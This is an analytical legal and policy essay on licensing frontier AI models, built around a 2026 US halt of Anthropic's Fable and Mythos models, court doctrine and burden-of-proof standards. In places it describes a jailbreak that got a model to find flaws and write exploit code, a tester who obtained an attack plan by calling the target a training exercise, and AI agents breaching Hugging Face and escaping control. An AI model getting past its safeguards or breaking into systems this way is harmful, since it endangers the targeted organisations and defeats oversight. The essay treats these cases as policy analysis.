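The public learned the letter's contents from the press. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, Dawn reported, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He did not explain which military uses he meant, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

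Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

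*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the particular flaws. If weaker public models can do the same thing, the jailbreak gave an attacker no added capability. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted. Officials could reasonably worry that a method that worked once would also work for more dangerous requests, since the model behind the safeguards was Mythos. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests too, and that the method unlocked only requests within this safety margin.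 Outsiders can't settle the point, because the government published neither Amazon's report nor an assessment of its own.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the halt and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, that is awkward for the Department, which stopped Fable on the ground that the earlier safeguards were inadequate.

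It is also unclear why Lutnick changed his mind. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. In his withdrawal letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Another developer could not tell from this what level of risk is acceptable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

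### The voluntary review

Ten days before the halt, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This clause probably does not make Lutnick's letter unlawful, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute.

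Still, the halt changed what "voluntary" meant. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards this as de facto licensing, although it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. The Cato Institute opposes formal licensing but thinks this version is worse, because the government gives no public reasons and companies have nowhere to appeal.

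A company that complies with a request has no order to challenge. But officials cannot always escape review by calling a demand voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission's veiled threats to book distributors amounted to censorship. That precedent helps an AI company only if the restriction affects speech.

### Why the June order was hard to challenge

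Someone who loses before a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court asks whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), part of the export-control statute, removes that option by exempting export-control decisions from the Act's whole chapter on judicial review. It also exempts them from the Act's rules on public comment, hearings and licences. The exceptions concern penalties, so Anthropic could have got a formal hearing if it had broken the order and faced a fine, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution.

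A challenger can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers. An ultra vires claim is very hard to win, because the challenger must show that officials plainly exceeded their authority and ignored a clear, mandatory limit in the statute. A mistaken finding of fact is not enough. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a trade blacklist after finding that it used forced labour. The mill disputed the finding, but the D.C. Circuit refused it a preliminary injunction. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

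The best argument against the June order is that using a model is not an export. A user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Department treated remote use of software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

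The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, so giving them access also gives them the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review gives a reason to doubt this. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much effort, from the machine-readable version, yet showing a foreigner that version in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that some answers could be controlled technology, such as those that help someone develop software for cyberattacks. But this theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards cannot block those answers.

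The provision on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited is also limited to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. The Department asked for comments on artificial intelligence in general in 2018, but a challenger could argue that this was no substitute for a decision about models like Mythos.

A judge who read the statute without deferring to the Department's interpretation, as *Loper Bright* requires, could easily conclude that the Department had exceeded its authority. The government might still win an ultra vires case, because a doubtful reading of a statute is not necessarily a plain violation of it.

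One of Anthropic's customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and got its models back sooner than most lawsuits reach a first ruling.

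### A refusal under a licensing law

Suppose Congress let an agency refuse any model that poses a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties, and left the Administrative Procedure Act in force. A court would decide for itself what that phrase means, but would defer to the agency on scientific predictions, as in *Baltimore Gas*. It would also judge the refusal only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, under the rule the Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Officials could not justify an unexplained refusal letter by giving interviews afterwards.

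The agency would have to explain how its test results show a danger. In an invented example, testers get past a model's safeguards and have it attack 50 recently repaired flaws in power-grid software. It exploits 30 of them, while the best model already on sale exploits 4. The agency explains how attackers could use the model before utilities install the repairs, answers the developer's objections, and explains why limiting access to vetted users would not be enough. A court would probably uphold the refusal even though the agency cannot say how likely a blackout is, because a reasonable expert could draw each of the agency's inferences.

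The June order would probably have failed this test. The government published no comparison with other models, and Anthropic's comparison favoured Anthropic. Lutnick said he feared foreign military intelligence, but his order also covered Legion's Canadian developers. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and an agency that treats similar cases differently has to explain why. Officials may have had good answers in classified files, which a judge can read in private, but only if somebody wrote the reasoning down before the decision.

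In a 2025 paper that tries to anticipate the lawsuits AI licensing would provoke, Mark and Scher say that licensing would need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. The remedy is presumably a temporary power to act before that procedure is complete, and the June episode is a good argument for a short time limit.

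### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means that officials must tell the owner their reasons and listen to the reply. A court can enforce this requirement even when it cannot review the decision itself. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon. Congress had put the President's decision beyond judicial review, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

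Anthropic could have made much the same complaint. The government's best answer would have been urgency. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's inspectors to seize poultry they thought was rotten and destroy it without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. That reasoning is less convincing when a statute bars most of that later lawsuit.

Mark and Scher consider the due-process risk for licensing negligible. They advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because due process protects only what people already have or have a legal right to. Their assessment of the risk seems right for a company applying to release a new model, but it understates the risk for a model already on sale, like Fable, whose developer and customers have contracts that a halt would interrupt.

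### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer would have to show that a licence restricts speech at all. Mark and Scher divide a model into parts. They think training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with each other. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a licence to publish an encryption program, a federal court held that source code is speech for this reason. (The Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion, so the ruling does not bind anyone.)

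Mark and Scher argue that weights are different because nobody expresses an idea to another person through a trillion numbers, which are closer to instructions for a machine. This is partly persuasive, but paper and ink are not speech either, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' use of them. Opponents of licensing can argue that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so a rule about the weights is in effect a rule about the text they produce.

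A model's outputs have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights, but think that people who write with one keep theirs. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar they cite, emphasises the reader's rights instead. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whose authors may have no First Amendment rights. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to call a chatbot's output speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive it.

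Even if a model is partly speech, a court might not apply its strictest test. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court would probably treat a licence that depends on whether a model can break into computers the same way. Refusing a model because of its political answers would restrict content, and a court would almost certainly strike the refusal down.

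### How real must the harm be?

*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) is the leading case on evidence for restrictions that are not aimed at content. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, fearing that the stations would otherwise go out of business. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule will relieve them in a direct and material way. The Court sent the case back for more evidence. Three years later, on a record of tens of thousands of pages, it upheld the rule by five votes to four, asking only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

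So *Turner* requires the government to have evidence about the harm, but not to prove that disaster is probable. The restriction also must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Boston trial's estimate of an 85% chance that AI helped novices with laboratory tasks might support a rule requiring developers to test for such help, but it would hardly support a ban on a model that millions of people use for other things.

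The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), set a much higher standard. The government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused by six votes to three because prior restraints, orders that block publication in advance, face a heavy presumption against them. Justice Stewart would have allowed one only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and no estimate of AI risk is close to that certain. Judges have occasionally been more flexible about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

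Mark and Scher think the Pentagon Papers standard would apply if the government classified AI research and stopped scientists from publishing it. They expect courts to treat a licence for releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set out requirements for such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The board had to decide quickly, keep any restraint before a court ruling brief, and go to court to prove its case. Anthropic's October draft fits these requirements best because a judge decides before a model is blocked. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is more vulnerable to challenge, although a developer could at least bring its First Amendment claim immediately.

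The government's most useful precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A group of Americans wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish organisation that the United States lists as terrorist, how to petition the United Nations and resolve disputes peacefully. Federal law made that a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that on national security the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Justice Breyer dissented, objecting that the government had produced no evidence that teaching peaceful methods would help terrorists. The Court deferred similarly in January 2025, when it accepted a prediction about how China might use Americans' data and upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

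In both cases the danger came from a foreign enemy, and Congress had decided that it was serious. A refusal based on the risk that China would use a model for cyberattacks would be easier to defend under *Holder*, especially if a new statute included findings about that danger. The risk that a model would escape its developer's control has no obvious foreign element, so a court might look more closely at the evidence for a refusal based on it.

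### Which refusals would stand

The table gives the likely results under a licensing statute that allows refusal for a foreseeable and material risk, assuming the agency gave notice and heard the developer.

| Basis for the refusal | Likely result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a test that the statute requires | Stands | The agency need not estimate any risk |
| Repeated tests show far more dangerous abilities than other models have, and the safeguards fail | Probably stands | The evidence concerns this model, and experts could reasonably infer danger |
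| The model broke into a real company's systems, and the developer has not fixed the cause | Probably stands | The harm is not conjectural |
| One narrow jailbreak, without a comparison with other models | Probably falls | Nothing shows that the model adds to the danger |
| Forecasters' estimates of human extinction | Probably falls | They are not about this model |
| The model's political opinions | Falls | The First Amendment |

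Under the export-control statute, a judge might never consider the evidence in the first five rows. Only the refusal in the last row would clearly be open to challenge, because constitutional claims are still allowed.

A court could strike down even a well-supported refusal if its real purpose was to punish the developer for its views. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), once a challenger shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for a decision, the government must prove that it would have made the same decision without that speech. Anthropic had some basis for a retaliation claim. Earlier in 2026, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the June order. The request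 to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were also worried about the technology. But they made only a request to OpenAI, whereas Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, although Sacks says officials had asked Anthropic first.

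## Who should have to prove what before a frontier model is licensed?

Courts mostly apply the burden of proof set by the licensing law, so the legislature has more influence over refusals than the judges who review them. For frontier models, the choice of who bears that burden could decide nearly every case, because neither a developer nor a regulator can yet show how likely a catastrophe is. Some people want developers to prove that their models are safe, others want the government to prove that the models are dangerous, and a third group would vary the standard depending on the decision.

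### If the developer must prove safety

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the information. It trained the model, ran the tests and knows which tests it skipped. If missing evidence helped applicants, a company that suspected its safeguards failed in Portuguese would have a reason not to test them in Portuguese. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting before release. He accepts that the catastrophes are still theoretical, but points out that the capabilities, especially in hacking, already exist.

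A developer could present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. High-hazard industries began to adopt safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics at the time complained that companies followed design rules without assessing the safety of the whole system. In several countries, nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways now need an approved safety case before they can operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case, illustrated here with examples adapted from the paper's sketch for an AI model.

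| Part | What the developer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A definition of "safe enough" | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Arguments | Reasons why the evidence shows that the model meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if somebody tries |
| Evidence | Facts that support the arguments | Capability evaluations, outside testers' reports and expert judgements about which abilities are dangerous |
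| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Users reach the model only through the company's servers, and large later improvements require a new case |

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing case otherwise. The developer must provide good test results and also explain why a model that passes those tests is safe.

The developer of a weak model can simply argue that it can't do much harm. This "inability" argument no longer works for hacking, at least for models as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards hold, that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues admit that no well-established methods yet support any of these arguments.

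Critics object that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. An online comment, *Can you say more about what part of this relates to a ban on AI development?*, asks whether any existing AI system could meet such a requirement. Buhl and colleagues reply that if nobody can make an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous model, nobody should deploy it yet. That reply is consistent, but it makes the choice of safety objective crucial. No known test could show a yearly risk below 1 in 10 million, but a developer might well show that its safeguards had survived a stated amount of expert attack. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases may have to use objectives like the latter.

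A regulator that relies on developers' arguments may also come to depend on their expertise, and a subjective review leaves room for favouritism. Some critics in older industries say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators explain their decisions publicly and turn the best practices into fixed rules as the technology matures.

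### If the government must prove danger

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that AI models are too unlike drugs for drug-style approval to work. Researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of requests, and even its developer cannot stop it from confidently stating falsehoods. Lyons concludes that an official safety certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".

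AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) concludes that governments should regulate specific applications rather than models. A hospital's diagnostic tool, for instance, has a defined job that can be tested. This approach moves the burden from developers to users, as Ball (2025) explains in an article he co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. Advocates of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment, while advocates of regulating models prefer to concentrate the compliance work on developers and leave users free.

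Lyons is right that nobody can test every request, but his argument undermines the developer's assurances as much as the government's certificate. To justify release, he also needs to show that other protections are good enough. He relies on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations, and his example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public after finding how well it could hack. That was a sensible decision, but only one company made it, and two months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawsuits are also limited because, as Shavell pointed out, a company cannot pay for harm that far exceeds its assets.

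The AEI case is stronger on competition. Testing costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt Altman's sincerity but notes that established firms have often welcomed regulation because it keeps rivals out. A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its heaviest duties. The exemption would not help a start-up that grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

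The Cato Institute worries more about the officials. It expects any agency that can approve models to punish companies the government dislikes, and thinks the danger is greater for a product that can express opinions. Its main example is the 18-day halt of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, also objects to how secretively the administration has controlled releases. The two think tanks have so little in common that their shared complaint probably reflects more than a dislike of regulation.

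Cato's remedy is a statute limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulator. Those protections would help no matter who carries the burden of proof, because a vague word like "safe" lets an official favor friends or punish enemies. But putting the burden on the government adds some further protection, since officials who must produce evidence will find it harder to act on a grudge.

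### Where drug-style approval fits

Carpenter and Ezell examine the comparison with drugs more closely. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with an official veto, and they ask which features of the drug industry make it work.

Frontier AI has some of those features. A few well-known companies build most of the leading models. Training runs use so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice an unreported run. A company that expects to need approval for its next product also has a reason to be honest with the regulator, as drug companies do, although Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that this would happen in AI.

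The comparison with drugs is weaker for the product itself. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by extending an emergency order to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

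Testing is the most serious difficulty. Many AI tests use red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, but testers tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement would also require many more AI inspectors than there are now. US government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish their studies. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 requirements for follow-up studies.

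Approval regulation is still possible. The federal drug law of 1906 gave officials no veto over new drugs, and Congress added one only in the 1930s, as testing methods improved. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early solo draft of the paper, suggested that AI rules might be easier to reverse than other regulations, so a government could try parts of the drug-approval system without committing to all of it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, similarly want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to act. The weakness of learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell concede, is that the first severe accident may be hard to recover from.

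Foreign developers complicate any of these plans, because strict rules in one country may drive laboratories to another. The history of drug regulation is mildly reassuring, because European standards were once looser than American ones and Europe moved towards the stricter system. But a drug has to enter a country to hurt people there, while a hacker abroad can attack American companies with a model that was never sold in the United States. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes two main proposals, slowing Chinese development and making an agreement with China. Licensing does neither. Refusing to license an American model protects people only until foreign models can do the same damage.

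### If the standard depends on the decision

Supporters of the third position think the standard of evidence should vary with the severity and reversibility of the harm. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ethyl* that severity matters. Reversibility matters too, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. The same evidence might therefore justify refusing to let a company publish the weights while allowing supervised access to the model.

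Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform such decisions but not determine them. They want a regulator or company to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone estimates the risk, so that nobody can choose a limit to fit the result. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or the regulator, or pay outsiders to run more tests. The regulator might also have a veto.

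A law could set two limits on risk, as Britain does for nuclear power. There, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Such limits are hard to choose even for familiar hazards. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they vary by industry and country from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

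A regulator must also decide what to compare a model with. If it counts only the risk a model adds to what competitors are about to release, every company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others. But if it ignores competitors, it may refuse a model that adds no risk. Koessler and colleagues leave this open. A reasonable compromise would be to compare a model with those already available and disregard predictions about what rivals will release.

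Because current estimates are so poor, it makes sense to let an estimate start an inquiry but not settle it. This also gives officials more discretion, which worries Cato. The statute could narrow that discretion by specifying what must happen when an estimate exceeds the limit, such as a particular set of tests and a deadline for the decision.

### One application, five standards

In a hypothetical case, a company applies for a license to release a model to the public through its own servers. With its safeguards off, the model broke into 12 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. The best model already on sale broke into 3. With its safeguards on, the model refused hundreds of requests for help with attacks, but one tester obtained a complete attack plan by calling the target a training exercise. The company has blocked that wording but has not checked whether similar wordings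 work.

The company estimates a 1 in a million chance that its model will contribute to a $50 billion cyberattack, while a critic estimates 1 in 20. Neither has good data on how many attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do, so the licensing body trusts neither figure. The table assumes that a legislature has copied each standard into a law on AI models.

| Standard | Decision | Main reason |
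|---|---|---|
| Zoning's speculation rule | Approve if the company retests and repairs the safeguards | The tests are real evidence of possible misuse, but the $50 billion attack is speculation |
| Significant risk | Approve | The agency cannot show that a significant risk of catastrophe more likely than not exists |
| Applicant proves safety | Refuse for now | The company has not shown that its safeguards work |
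| Reasonable scientific doubt | Refuse | Respectable doubts would remain even after a retest |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Restrict for up to 45 days, and longer only with better evidence | The results probably support a preliminary determination but may not support a final order |

**Zoning's speculation rule.** The testers studied this particular model, so their results are much better evidence than a neighbour's general fear of accidents. A board could reasonably find that people would misuse the model for ordinary hacking. A Utah board would then have to approve the model if conditions could substantially reduce the harm, and requiring repairs and a retest probably would. Objectors in Pennsylvania would fail because they could not show a high probability of unusual harm. A Georgia board could refuse approval.

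**Significant risk.** Under the Benzene test, the agency may cautiously assume that a model that breaks into simulated networks can break into some real ones. But it still wouldn't know how many people would try or how much damage they would do. If the statute also covered ordinary cybercrime, the agency would have a much better chance of showing significant risk, because insurers and police keep records of those losses. The definition of harm can therefore matter as much as the standard of proof.

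**If the applicant must prove safety**, the company loses because it skipped an obvious test, much as a drug company loses if it has not tested its drug by every reasonably applicable method. It can run the test and apply again. It could then win if the law requires safeguards that withstand expert attack, but not if it must prove that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

**Reasonable scientific doubt.** Under the *Waddenzee* test, a retest would probably not be enough, because respected experts could still doubt that laboratory results predict what real attackers will do. Delay would do the most harm under this standard. A hospital that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its own network might have to wait years, while criminals kept looking for the same weaknesses with other tools. The legislature could add an exception for overriding public interest, as the Habitats Directive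 does.

**Imminent catastrophic risk.** The FRONTIER Act has no licence application, so the Secretary of Commerce would have to intervene. An attack costing more than $1 billion is foreseeable, since the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by a White House estimate. The Secretary could probably also show "adequate evidence" that this model adds to the danger. A final order would be harder to defend, because the Secretary would have to explain why the risk is material without a credible estimate of its probability.

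Under the US House of Representatives' bill, the Secretary could restrict some uses of a model without stopping the whole model. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing, and it must state what would end it. In this case, an order could block hacking-related requests from unvetted users until outside testers had checked the safeguards.

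### Refusing because a test is missing

In three of the five decisions, the missing retest matters more than the argument about catastrophe. A legislature could base a licensing law on this, as Anthropic's June framework partly does, and let officials refuse any model whose developer has not completed the required tests. Developers would then know how to get a licence.

The law would also need a pass mark, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks. For example, it could allow the public release of a model that breaks into most test networks only if independent experts have spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. This would give both sides something they can check, though it wouldn't prove that the risk is low. Someone would still have to choose the number of hours, and rough risk estimates could help, as Koessler and colleagues propose.

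A testing law that sets no passing standard mostly produces paperwork. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI (2026), argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which a model that fails its inspection can still go on sale. ARI wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards.

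Industry could capture the fixed tests too. Large companies would lobby for tests they already run, and Buhl and colleagues note that lobbyists may find it easier to influence rulemaking than the review of individual safety cases. Fixed tests also go out of date. A sensible law might combine a short list of compulsory tests with a safety case that explains what the list leaves out.

### Staged access

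A regulator could also approve a model in stages, first for a few hundred vetted security firms, then for business customers, and finally for the public. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of companies so they could improve their defences. The delay is itself useful because it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model.

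A first stage with few incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because vetted users are not trying to defeat the safeguards. The first stage should therefore include people the company pays to attack the model, and the regulator should give their results much more weight than the low number of incidents among other users.

Each stage also has to be reversible, which rules out publishing the weights early. Even then, customers will come to depend on the model and complain if officials withdraw it, creating pressure like that which Justice Douglas feared from half-built reactors. The regulator can limit this pressure by publishing the conditions for the next stage before the first one begins.

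Staged access cannot prevent harm that a model causes before any customer gets it. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, and a thief could steal such a model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug, by contrast, mostly sits on a shelf. They ask whether large training runs, as well as releases, should need regulators' approval. There would be little to test at that stage, so officials could reasonably ask only for evidence of good security and isolation.

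The FRONTIER Act relies on reports and emergency orders to regulate models that developers use internally. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from these models, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, but objects that the government could still act only on large events. A modest addition would let officials suspend the experiment involved in any escape until the developer had found and fixed the cause. Officials would need to prove only that the escape happened.

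### A lower standard for delay than for a ban

A short delay does far less harm than a permanent refusal, so a regulator should need less evidence to impose one. Let *D* be the loss from the delay, *H* the loss from the feared attack, *p* the probability of that attack if the model goes ahead now, and *q* the chance that testing during the delay will find and remove the danger. The delay is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, that is, when *p* is greater than *D*/(*q* × *H*).

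Suppose the model in the example would bring $20 billion in benefits, and a two-month delay for testing would cost $500 million. If the feared loss is $50 billion, a permanent refusal makes sense only if *p* is above 40%. If testing has an even chance of finding and removing the danger, the delay makes sense if *p* is above 2%. The critic's estimate of 5% would justify the delay but not the ban. If she feared a loss of $5 trillion, the thresholds would fall to 0.4% and 0.02%, and her estimate would justify a ban as well.

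Under the formula, the loss from a mistaken delay is a fortieth of the loss from a mistaken ban. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a delay, although it does not make her 5% estimate any more reliable. A statute could require reasonable grounds for the first delay and a preponderance of the evidence for an extension. The officials would have to prove facts they can test, such as that the model has a dangerous ability and its safeguards fail, but not that a catastrophe is likely.

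Repeated delays could add up to a ban that nobody has justified. Each round of tests that finds nothing weakens the case for waiting, because the next round is usually less likely to find something. If *q* falls to 10% after two months of clean results, a second delay requires a *p* above 10%, so even the critic should let the model go ahead.

The FRONTIER Act only partly reflects this, because the new finding it requires for each renewal could apparently be based on the same test results. A stricter law would end the order unless officials had learned something new that supported it. Since the company holds most of the evidence, it might then refuse to cooperate and wait for the order to expire. The law could prevent this by not counting any time during which the company withholds a required test or denies testers access to the model.
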